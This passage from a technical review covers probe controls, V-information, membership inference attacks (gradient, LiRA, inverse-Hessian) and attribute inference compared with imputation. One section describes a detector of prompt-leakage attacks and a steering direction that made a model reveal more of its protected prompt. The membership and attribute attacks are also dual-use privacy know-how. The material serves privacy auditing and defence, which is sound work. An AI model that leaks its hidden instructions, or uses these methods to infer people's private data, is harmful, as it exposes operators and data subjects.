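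The random-tag scores explain the conflict. When Li and colleagues changed only the weights of the underlying network, the hidden-layer probe's score fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Control accuracy must therefore partly measure how easily a probe can tell words apart in a given representation.

Hewitt and Liang's own results support this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second and 75.7% on an untrained version of the network. They used the difference between the first two layers to question a common finding that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Its lead on real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, may exist only because words are easier to recognise there. This reading is sensible, but it means that selectivity compares the capacity of two probes only when both read the same representation.

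The untrained network is a useful control because it shows how much a probe can achieve from the input alone, after layers that have learned nothing. It suits separate probes better than prompting, which relies on the network itself to perform the task. A random network may be unable to follow a prompt, so prompting's low score there is weak evidence that prompting could not memorise, especially as it got 74.48% of the random tags right on the trained network.

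### Putting the attacker's capacity into the definition

V-information, the measure Xu and colleagues introduced, gives the two camps a common scale. Let V be the set of classifiers available to the attacker. Each classifier f in V can take either a representation x or a null input ∅, which *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with this measure, describes as carrying no information about the answer. The definition then has three parts:

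H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) for any f in V

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The first line is the no-signal baseline, measured in bits of uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker has the representation. The difference is the information this attacker can use. If V contains every possible function, this difference equals the ordinary mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate.

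*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can put information out of an attacker's reach, as encryption does. Suppose a representation has two entries, each independently positive or negative with equal probability, and the secret is whether their signs agree. The representation determines the secret, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear classifier can only guess, because neither sign reveals anything alone and no straight line separates the two cases. The V-information for linear classifiers is therefore zero. Adding a small hidden layer to the classifier is enough to raise it to almost 1 bit.

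If an evaluation reports 0 bits for linear attackers and 1 bit for attackers with a hidden layer, both results are correct because they describe different attackers. Evaluators don't need to decide which probe is the proper one.

Average leakage can be low even when a few people are badly exposed. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a measure for single cases, pointwise V-information, which compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the input. If an attacker gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 10% without the embedding and 80% with it, the embedding supplies log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits about that patient. The value is negative when the embedding lowers that probability.

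However, the definition leaves out the training budget. V is the set of functions the attacker could use, and taking the minimum over V amounts to assuming that the attacker finds the best one. A real attacker has limited examples and tuning trials, and may do worse with a larger family of functions than with a smaller one. The Turkish result shows how far an estimate can be from the ideal. Two V-information scores are comparable only if their probes had the same training data and tuning.

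### Random labels that no probe could learn

Two papers from 2026 use test data on which memorising the training labels would not help. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) study why language models miscount the letters in words. They train probes on the model's activations to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word. They argue that control tasks do not suit this setting because no word appears in both the training and the test data, a token's ID does not reveal its spelling, and the probe is a single linear layer.

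The first reason is the strongest. When the training and test sets share no words, Hewitt and Liang's ceiling falls to chance, so a probe would fail a word-level control task whatever its capacity, and the task could not measure that capacity. But related words can still fall on opposite sides of the split. "Distribution" and "distributions" both contain three i's, so a probe could reuse what it memorised about one for the other. Keeping all the forms of a word on the same side would prevent this.

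Word length is another possible shortcut. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that read only the length would beat chance. Balancing the number of words per count, as Datta and colleagues do, does not balance word lengths. A control task with random labels would not reveal the shortcut either, because random labels have no connection with length. A second probe that receives only the length would be a better comparison.

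In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a random-label control on a detector of prompt-leakage attacks, in which a user tries to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions or private documents. The detector appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's message and records the probability the model assigns to each word of that sentence. A classifier with 16 hidden units turns these probabilities into a risk score. The detector's AUC was at least 0.94 across eleven models, even when both the attacks and the protected texts were new.

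As a control, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels across individual samples and retrained the classifier. The AUC fell to between 0.500 and 0.531. They conclude that the detector had not memorised specific samples and that nothing had contaminated the evaluation. The control helps to exclude errors such as test labels leaking into training, but it is a weak test of capacity. Labels shuffled sample by sample follow no rule that could carry over to new samples, so even a classifier with a million hidden units should score about 0.5.

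Hewitt and Liang's random tags work differently because they are attached to words that recur in the test data. The equivalent here would be to give each attack template and each harmless question its own random label and keep that label whenever the message recurs. The test set with familiar messages would then show how well the detector recognises them.

### Correlates that survive a shuffle

Shuffled labels have a more basic limitation. Suppose an attacker uses a probe to infer from the embedding of a medical note whether the patient has a certain disease. Half the notes come from a clinic where 80% of patients have it, and half from a clinic where 20% do. The probe recognises the clinic from its writing style and is right 80% of the time without using any information about the patient.

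Shuffling the labels across all notes breaks the disease's link to both the note and the clinic. Accuracy on the control falls to 50%, and the selectivity is 30 points. This shows that the probe found a real regularity, but the selectivity would be the same if it had read symptoms. The shuffle breaks the link between the labels and every correlate of the secret, so the control cannot show which correlate the probe used.

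If the experimenter instead shuffles the labels within each clinic, each clinic keeps its own rate, so a control probe that recognises the clinic still scores 80% and the selectivity is zero. Conditional V-information makes a similar comparison. It measures, in bits, how much the representation adds for an attacker who already knows the clinic. Knowing the clinic lowers the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72, and the note's style then adds nothing. Both methods work only for correlates that the experimenter has thought of and recorded.

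Zhang and colleagues' other tests revealed a serious weakness that a random-label control can miss. One version of their detector dropped the added sentence and used the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.954 for familiar kinds of hidden-instruction attacks but only 0.611 for new ones, which suggests that it relied on surface patterns in the wording. With shuffled labels, this version would almost certainly have scored about 0.5 too.

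They also replaced the sentence about leaking with unrelated sentences, which is close to a matched control. On Llama-3.1-70B, with new attacks and new protected texts, the original sentence gave an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.642 for "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together." and 0.863 for "The capital of France is Paris." The wording about leaking therefore adds 0.339 or 0.118, depending on the control, so one unrelated sentence is not enough to measure its effect.

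### Shuffling within positions

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their controls around a correlate they already knew about. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the hidden state at each step of the written reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and called the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer. A linear probe tried to predict from a state alone whether it was recovering, always on questions outside its training data. Averaged over 25 tasks, its AUC was 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

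States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by working out a state's position and predicting the success rate there. The two controls test this in different ways:

- The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, drawn at the task's overall success rate. A probe can learn it only by recognising positions and remembering an arbitrary label for each, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to remember words.
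- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which question's state succeeds becomes random.

| Model | Real labels (AUC) | Origin control (AUC) | Within-position control (AUC) | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
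| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probe can identify positions to some extent. The within-position control is more important because it measures how much the real link between position and success contributes. On average, that link raises the AUC only 0.05 above chance for LLaMA and 0.03 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result.

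Mehrafarin and Konstas report that within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. In the weakest case, a task about causal judgements, Qwen's probe had an AUC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, so the control scored 0.482. Part of that difference comes from the control falling below chance, which is why the control's own score matters. The control probes also reused the regularisation strength chosen for the real labels, so they were tuned less than the probes they were compared with. Separate tuning might raise their scores a little.

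The second control holds position fixed but no other correlate. States from an easy question may be more likely to recover the answer at any position, and the activations may encode that the question is easy. Shuffling labels across questions breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its labels, so a probe that detects easy questions would still appear selective. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this, because every question would keep its own success rate.

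Researchers can also test a probe causally by steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this test. If the push consistently changes the model's behaviour, the representation probably influences that behaviour, though a push may alter several features at once. Zhang and colleagues built such a direction from the difference between successful and failed leakage attacks. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it generally raised both the detector's score and the amount of protected text that the model revealed. Both groups consisted of attacks, so the direction cannot simply reflect the difference between an attack and an ordinary question. Shuffling the labels could not have ruled out that explanation.

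An attacker has less reason to care whether the model uses the information the probe reads. If an embedding reveals a patient's clinic, and the clinic suggests the diagnosis, the embedding has leaked something about the patient even if the model uses neither fact. But if everyone already knows which clinic the patient attends, the 80% belongs to the no-signal baseline and the embedding has added nothing.

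## Membership inference with access to model weights

Membership inference means telling whether a record was in a model's training data. When members and non-members are equally common, random guessing is right half the time. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs, which may be only the predicted class or the probabilities of all classes. An attacker with white-box access also has the weights and can compute hidden activations and gradients. A record's gradient measures how fast the loss (the model's error on that record) would change as each weight changed.

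Attackers often train reference models, also called shadow models, like those of Hayes and colleagues, to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues introduced the technique. The attacker chooses each shadow model's training data and therefore knows its members. The attacker then queries the shadow models on members and non-members, trains a classifier on the labelled outputs and applies it to the target. An attacker who already knows some of the target's members can train the classifier on those instead.

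### A classifier that reads gradients

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that gradients reveal membership. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of training records. This pushes the gradients of those records towards zero, but not the gradients of records outside the training set. Their attack classifier receives a record's gradients, the hidden-layer outputs, the prediction, the correct label and the loss. For the results below, the attacker knows half of the target model's training set and tries to identify the rest.

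| Data and target model | Black-box | Layer outputs | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (images), AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

The largest gain is 6.6 points, for DenseNet, based on the 67.7% given for the black-box attack in the paper's results table. The paper's introduction gives 54.5% for the same attack, which would make the gain 19.8 points.

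The gradient attack also has a much larger classifier. Each kind of input passes through its own network, and a shared network combines the results. Based on the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the black-box classifier for Purchase100, which consists of the networks for the prediction, label and loss plus the shared network, has about 140,000 weights. The network for the last layer's gradient starts with 1,000 filters. If their output passes to the next layer without being reduced, this network alone has at least 12.9 million weights, roughly 90 times as many.

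The layer-output experiment partly tests the effect of capacity. It adds networks to the classifier and gains at most 0.4 points, so extra parameters alone do not raise the score. But even using all four hidden layers of the Purchase100 model, the classifier would have only about 480,000 weights, far fewer than the gradient version.

For AlexNet, the new signal is mostly old information in a new form. In a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the last layer's weights is

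(p − y)hᵀ

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and h is the activations that enter the last layer. An attacker who reads layer outputs and knows the label already has all three. The last layer's gradient alone scored 75.10%, and adding every other gradient and output raised this to just 75.18%. Most of the half-point gain over layer outputs must therefore come from how the classifier receives or processes the information. Nasr and colleagues report this breakdown only for AlexNet, and the larger gains on DenseNet, Texas100 and Purchase100 may owe more to the earlier layers.

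The paper lacks a matched control, which would keep the gradient network but feed it gradients from a shadow model that never trained on the record. These gradients would have the right format and still reflect how difficult the record is, but they would contain no information about the target's training set.

### Threshold attacks as a stronger baseline

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tested the other side of the comparison. They suspected that earlier work had underestimated black-box attacks by relying on neural attack classifiers with badly chosen settings. Their replacements compute one number from the model's output and compare it with a threshold. The simplest good one uses the probability p_y that the model gives to the correct class y and guesses "member" if it is high enough. Another uses a modified entropy:

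Mentr = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i)

Ordinary entropy is zero for any fully confident prediction, right or wrong, while this version is zero if the prediction is right and infinite if it is wrong. The attacker uses a shadow model to set a separate threshold for each class.

| Data | White-box network | Black-box network | Best threshold attack | Lead over the better black-box attack (points) |
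|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 68.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR100 (DenseNet) | 74.3% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 0.6 |
| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 5.8 |

On Texas100 and CIFAR100, most of the apparent benefit of access to the weights came from comparison with a weak black-box attack. The remaining gaps of 0.5 and 0.6 points are about one standard error for test sets as large as those Nasr and colleagues used, so they may be due to chance. On Purchase100, the threshold attack did slightly worse than the black-box network, and the white-box attack stayed ahead of both, by 5.8 points over the network and 6.3 over the threshold attack.

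Capacity cannot explain why the per-class thresholds did better on two datasets, because the thresholds are just 100 numbers. On Texas100, a single threshold for all classes would have scored 64.8% at best, and the white-box attack would have led by 3.5 points instead of 0.5. The weak baseline mainly lacked an adjustment for how confident the model usually is about each class.

### The argument that the loss is enough

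Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack uses the weights only to compute the loss. An attacker who can obtain the loss by querying the model then gains nothing from white-box access. This result suggests why controlling for model capacity and training budget matters so much.

The main assumption concerns the randomness of training. Two runs on the same data end with different weights θ, and the proof assumes that they follow the distribution

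P(θ | members) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

The sum runs over the members zᵢ, ℓ is the loss, and the temperature T sets how random training is. The probability of the weights depends only on their total loss, and a lower loss makes them more likely.

Now take a record z whose membership is unknown, and let p(θ) be the distribution of weights after training on the other members only. If z was not a member, the target's weights come from p(θ). If it was, the formula multiplies p(θ) by one more factor and rescales:

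P(θ | z is a member) = e^{−ℓ(θ,z)/T} p(θ) / ∫ e^{−ℓ(t,z)/T} p(t) dt

By Bayes' rule, the attacker needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. The term p(θ), which contains everything else about the weights, cancels. With even prior odds, this leaves

P(z is a member | θ) = σ((τ(z) − ℓ(θ,z)) / T)

τ(z) = −T log ∫ e^{−ℓ(t,z)/T} p(t) dt

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}) turns a score into a probability. The quantity τ(z) is roughly the loss z would have under models not trained on it. If T is 0.5, τ(z) is 0.9 and the observed loss is 0.3, the probability of membership is σ(1.2), or 77%. An attacker who does not know the other members averages this probability over the possible sets of other members.

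Under the theorem, the attacker still has to estimate τ(z), which differs for every record and cannot be calculated exactly. Yeom and colleagues' attack uses one constant for all records, and Song and Mittal's uses one per class. If the theorem applies, a white-box attack can beat a black-box one simply because the black-box attacker estimated τ(z) badly. This explanation fits the results on Texas100 and CIFAR100. On Purchase100, either one threshold per class is still too coarse or the assumption about training fails.

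### Shadow models as budget

An attacker can estimate a separate threshold for each record by training more shadow models. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. Train N shadow models on random halves of the available data, so that each record is in the training set of about half of them.
2. For the record in question, take the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct class and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed.
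3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. Compute φ for the target model and divide its density under the first curve by its density under the second.

Suppose the curves for some record centre on 6 if it was a member and 3 if it was not, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives 5.5. This value is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the record was a member.

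The full attack used 256 shadow models on most datasets and 64 on ImageNet, a large image collection. An offline version uses less compute because it trains only models without the target record, 128 on most datasets and 32 on ImageNet. Training one model on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, took six minutes, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours.

Carlini and colleagues gave 256 shadow models to every attack that uses them, to keep this budget equal. Detection here means the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

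| Attack | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold (no shadow models) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Neural classifier on shadow outputs | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| Thresholds per class (Song and Mittal) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% |
| Thresholds per record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

With equal numbers of shadow models, LiRA finds about five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the next attack in the table, but it also uses more queries. It queries the target on 18 versions of each image, including shifted and mirrored copies. With one query it detects 5.6% of members, so the extra queries account for 2.8 points of its 6.7-point lead over per-record thresholds.

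The rest of the lead comes from making better use of the same shadow models, and those improvements depend on each other. On CIFAR-100, converting the probabilities to φ without fitting normal curves lowered the per-record attack's detection rate from 7.4% to 2.8%. Adding the curves raised it to 24.1%, so an experimenter who tested only the conversion would have discarded it.

Giving each attack the same number of shadow models can also favour one attack over another. With fewer than 64 shadow models, LiRA's estimates of each record's spread become unreliable, and it works better with one spread shared by all records. With a shared spread, LiRA nearly matches its best version using only 16 models. At 1,024 models, the shared spread does slightly worse than separate ones, at 7.9% against 8.4%. A fair comparison at 16 models would therefore let each attack use the settings that suit that number.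 An attack by Ye and colleagues sets its threshold directly from the observed losses, so with N shadow models it can't be set to a false-positive rate below 1/N. With 256 models that limit is about 0.4%, so the attack has no meaningful score at 0.1%.

Attack results depend on how closely the shadow models match the target, as well as on how many there are. Against one pre-trained network, detection fell from 5% to 4% when the shadow models had a different architecture from the target. Correctly guessing the target's data augmentation (the shifting and mirroring of images during training) mattered more than matching its architecture.

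On CIFAR-10, adding shadow models beyond 64 improved detection less and less, and the language-model attack of Hayes and colleagues levelled off similarly. Comparing attacks at several shadow-model counts shows whether a new attack is better in general or only needs fewer shadow models.

### Gradient norms at low false-positive rates

Carlini and colleagues also tried using the norm of a record's gradient, a single number that measures its overall size. Using the norm adds almost no capacity to the attack, so it tests the gradient signal more cleanly than a large network that reads every entry. The norm raised the AUC for both LiRA and an attack with one global threshold, but at low false-positive rates it was no better than the model's confidence.

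White-box access therefore helped rank records on average but did not help identify any of them with confidence. However, the test used only the gradient's norm, which discards its direction.

### The reply: training does not follow the assumed distribution

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the distribution assumed in the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues. That distribution describes training that adds carefully scaled noise at each step and shrinks the steps towards zero, whereas ordinary SGD takes steps of substantial size and gets its noise from the random choice of batches.

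Both accounts place the final weights w in a cloud around a minimum w*, but the clouds have different shapes. Under the assumed distribution, the weights spread widely in directions where the loss is flat and little where it is steep, so the loss alone determines how likely they are. Under SGD, the batch noise is strongest in the steep directions. The two effects roughly cancel, and the cloud is almost round. Leaving out momentum, regularisation and smaller terms, this gives

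log P(w) ≈ constant − S‖w − w*‖² / (2ηL*)

where S is the batch size, η the learning rate and L* the loss at the minimum. What matters now is the distance from the minimum, and two sets of weights with the same loss can be at different distances.

Adding a record z to the training set moves the minimum. Let g be the gradient of z, g₀ the average gradient of the other members, n the number of records and H the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves. Comparing the distances to the minimum with and without z leads to the score

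ℓ(w,z) − (1/η) [ (1/n)‖H⁻¹g‖² + 2(H⁻¹g₀)·(H⁻¹g) ]

The first term in the brackets measures how far z would move the weights, and the second measures whether z would move them in the same direction as the other records. At the end of training, the members' gradients nearly cancel, so if z is a member, the combined gradient of the others points opposite to its own. This makes the second term negative and raises the score.

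Suri and colleagues call this the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). It requires the weights and every training record except the one being tested, but no shadow models. The derivation assumes that training has settled near a minimum, that the loss is quadratic there, and that removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the loss at the minimum. Only experiments can show how much access to the weights improves on the best black-box attack.

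The experiments used small models, such as a Purchase100 network with 32 hidden units, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. The MNIST-Odd task is to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothes. SIF is an older white-box attack that also uses the Hessian.

| Attack | Weights | Other members known | Reference models | AUC, Purchase100 | AUC, MNIST-Odd | AUC, FashionMNIST |
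|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | no | no | 0 | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| SIF | yes | no | 0 | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| LiRA | no | no | 127 | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 |
| IHA | yes | yes | 0 | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 |

On Purchase100, IHA detected 7.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, against 1.0% for LiRA. Gradient norms did not improve detection at low false-positive rates, and a breakdown of the IHA score on a smaller version of Purchase100 suggests why. At a 1% false-positive rate, the size term alone detected 1.0% of members, no better than chance. The direction term alone detected 2.6%, and the two together detected 17.6%.

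SIF does no better than the loss threshold on any of the three datasets, so access to the weights did not guarantee a better attack. IHA's gain could come from knowing all the other members, so Suri and colleagues compared it with the L-attack, a black-box attack, also by Ye and colleagues, that has the same knowledge. For each record, the L-attack trains 100 reference models on all the other members. On the smaller Purchase100, it had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA, and Suri and colleagues conclude that IHA's advantage comes mainly from the weights.

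The L-attack is a weaker control than it looks. LiRA scored 0.767 in the same comparison without knowing the other members, which reduces the lead over the best black-box attack tested from 0.054 to 0.024. Extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack worse, so the L-attack must not be making full use of that knowledge. It also lacks models trained with the record, which LiRA has. A better control would use models trained with and without the record, with all the other members in every training set. This would take a lot of computation, since the L-attack already needs 100 models for each of 1,000 records, or 100,000 in total, while LiRA uses the same 127 for every record.

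At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the L-attack found 23.4% of a sample of 500 members and IHA found 23.0%. IHA is strong at much lower rates, finding 19% of members at 0.1%. With 100 models per record, the L-attack cannot target a rate below 1%, so this control cannot show whether IHA's detection at 0.1% comes from the knowledge or the weights.

There is better evidence that IHA uses a new signal: many of the members it finds are ones that LiRA misses. If IHA were only extracting the loss signal more efficiently, it should mostly find the same members as LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 30%, LiRA and the L-attack made the same decision about 73% of members. LiRA and IHA each found about 65% of members but made the same decision about only 44%, compared with about 54% expected if their decisions were unrelated.

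IHA loses much of its advantage over LiRA when the attacker does not know all the other members. When the attacker knew a random 90% of them, IHA's AUC on the smaller Purchase100 fell from 0.791 to 0.733, and its detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 19.1% to 4.2%. That detection rate was still higher than LiRA's 2.8%, but IHA's AUC was slightly lower than LiRA's. Suri and colleagues present IHA as a tool for auditors, who have the training data, and do not claim that it is a better attack for outsiders.

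Tuning also changes how IHA ranks against LiRA. IHA adds a small constant, the damping factor, to stabilise the inverse of the Hessian. On a four-layer network, the usual damping factor of 0.2 gave an AUC of 0.691 and detection of 0.2%, while LiRA reached 0.843 and 9.1%. Raising the damping factor to 0.5 improved IHA to 0.768 and 12.1%, so it detected more members than LiRA despite its lower AUC. Suri and colleagues do not know how to choose the damping factor before an audit.

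For an auditor, access to the weights can partly replace the compute needed to train shadow models. Auditing 1,000 records of the small Purchase100 network took about one hour with IHA and three with LiRA, including the time to train the reference models. IHA also lets the model's owner train on data that LiRA would need for its reference models. Computing the exact Hessian is infeasible for larger networks, and the approximate version took 85 seconds per record, or almost 24 hours for 1,000 records.

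## Attribute inference compared with guessing without the model

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of someone's record and uses a model trained on that record to infer a missing attribute. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and diagnosis might use the model to infer their ethnicity. The no-signal baseline is imputation, which guesses the same attribute without the model, using only knowledge of the population.

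Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, give a decision rule for each. Let v be the known attributes and t a possible value of the unknown one. The imputer picks the most probable value:

imputation: the t that maximises Pr(t | v)

The attacker fills in each possible value in turn, submits the completed record to the model and notes V_y(v, t), the probability that the model gives to the record's true class y. The rule is then

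attack: the t that maximises Pr(t | v) · V_y(v, t)

Only the factor V_y comes from the model. Suppose the known attributes make someone 60% likely to be a woman, so the imputer guesses "woman". If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 for the female version of the record and 0.9 for the male version, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the attacker guesses "man".

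The attacker also has to know y, which the imputer's rule does not use. When the model's probabilities are accurate, V_y(v, t) equals Pr(y | v, t), and by Bayes' rule the product is proportional to Pr(t | v, y). The attack is then imputation by someone who also knows the class. A strictly matched control would also give the imputer y.

### Earlier attacks and the commonest value

Jayaraman and Evans compared these two rules with three other attacks on two datasets. Census19 holds about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US census survey, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Texas-100X holds about 925,000 hospital records, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures the patient had.

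The Yeom attack, from the same paper as the membership game, runs a membership test on each completed record and picks the commonest value among those that pass. CSMIA, by Mehnaz and colleagues, favours values for which the model predicts the right class and uses the model's confidence to choose between them. The confidence-only attack picks the value with the highest V_y. Jayaraman and Evans report these accuracies:

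| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Confidence only | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Confidence weighted by imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

In three of the four columns, always guessing the most common value equals or beats the Yeom attack, the confidence-only attack and CSMIA. The 6% scores for race come from the two attacks that don't account for how common each value is.

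The paper's text states that imputation outperforms those three attacks, but imputation loses to two of them by 4 points on gender in Census19. The weighted attack beats imputation by 1 to 5 points in every column. The standard deviations over five trials are below 1 point, so these small gains are probably not noise, but the model may contribute little to them. Men are more likely than women to earn over $90,000, so an imputer that knew the income class might close much of the 5-point gap on gender.

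### Precision on the top hundred

Jayaraman and Evans ran a second test, for an attacker who wants to find only a few people with a particular trait. The attacker ranks 10,000 patients from the Texas-100X training set and names the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. The score is the share of those 100 who are Hispanic. About 28% of all patients are Hispanic, so picking at random would score about 0.28.

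The black-box attack ranks patients by V_y with ethnicity set to "Hispanic". The white-box attack reads the model's neurons instead:

1. The attacker takes some records with known ethnicity and changes every non-Hispanic entry to "Hispanic".
2. The attacker runs all of these records through the model and measures how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with the patient's real ethnicity.
3. The ten most correlated neurons form a score, an average of their activations weighted by the correlations.
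4. The attacker sets each target's ethnicity to "Hispanic", runs the record through the model and ranks the targets by this score.

Changing the entries in the first step matters because the attacker will later have to enter "Hispanic" for everyone. Without this change, the attacker might select neurons that respond only to the entry itself. The best neuron had a correlation of 0.39. Jayaraman and Evans chose ten neurons after also trying 1, 2, 5 and 100, and those trials count toward the attack's budget.

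They also combined each attack with imputation, using a decision tree that takes both scores as inputs. The paper's summary table gives only these combined versions and calls them the black-box and white-box attacks. The fuller results separate them, for attackers with different numbers of records from the same population as the training data:

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
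|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.01 |
| Black-box alone | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.04 |
| Black-box with imputation | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| White-box alone | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| White-box with imputation | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |

According to the summary table's caption, imputation with 5,000 records outperforms both attacks, but the white-box attack scores 0.64 and imputation scores 0.62. The ranges overlap heavily, and the difference over five runs is less than one standard error, so neither method is clearly better at that size.

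With 500 records, the neurons alone scored 13 points higher than imputation, well outside the reported spread. Multiplying the neuron score by the imputer's probability, instead of using a tree, gave 0.62 with 500 records, the same as imputation with 5,000. On this measure, access to the weights made up for having about 4,500 fewer patient records.

The black-box attack alone does no better than chance. At 50 records, imputation is below chance, but a decision tree that combines the two scores 0.33. The tree alone may have produced this gain, for instance by learning to reverse a badly ordered imputation score. A matched control would be to train the same tree with the model's confidence scores shuffled among the patients. At 5,000 records, Jayaraman and Evans found that the tree's decision boundary barely depended on the model's confidence.

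### How a weak imputer manufactures leakage

An imputer that makes poor use of its data is a poorly matched control, and comparing an attack with it overstates how much the model leaks. The same happens if the imputer has fewer records than the attacker, or records from a less relevant source. In Texas-100X, an imputer trained on 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals scored 0.44 instead of 0.62.

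In the 50-record column, the white-box attack with imputation leads the imputer by 26 points, but 4 of those points arise because the imputer does worse than random picking. The same imputer scored 0.40 with 50 records from the seven largest hospitals, so its 0.24 on a sample from all the hospitals looks like an accident of sampling or training. With the records from the large hospitals, the attack again scored 0.50, so its lead was 10 points.

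Census19 has a more extreme case, where the task was to find Asian people, about 6% of the candidates. Imputation scored 0.91 with 5,000 records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.55 with 50, while the neurons alone scored 0.85, 0.82 and 0.67. More data should not make a competent imputer worse, since an attacker with 500 records could discard 450 of them and expect to score about 0.55. Doing so would cut the white-box lead at 500 records from 57 points to 27. The known attributes also include native country, so a hand-written rule based on it might do better still.

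Trying several predictors and keeping the best is a safer way to build the baseline. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, studied attackers who use a published synthetic table to infer the hidden attributes of real people. They conclude that "every better imputer is a better attack", and their results show that the best one is hard to identify in advance. One candidate is TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. Its developers claim that it beats all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, according to *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025).

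Golob and colleagues measured accuracy with more weight on rare values, so a constant guess at a yes-or-no attribute always scores 50. With 1,000 rows, TabPFN scored slightly higher than a random forest on two kinds of release (51.1 to 49.6 and 48.9 to 48.6). With 10,000 rows, it scored lower on the first kind (46.3 to 52.3). When income was the only hidden attribute, TabPFN scored 60.8 with 1,000 rows, compared with 70.1 for a small neural network.

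### Which data the imputer should have

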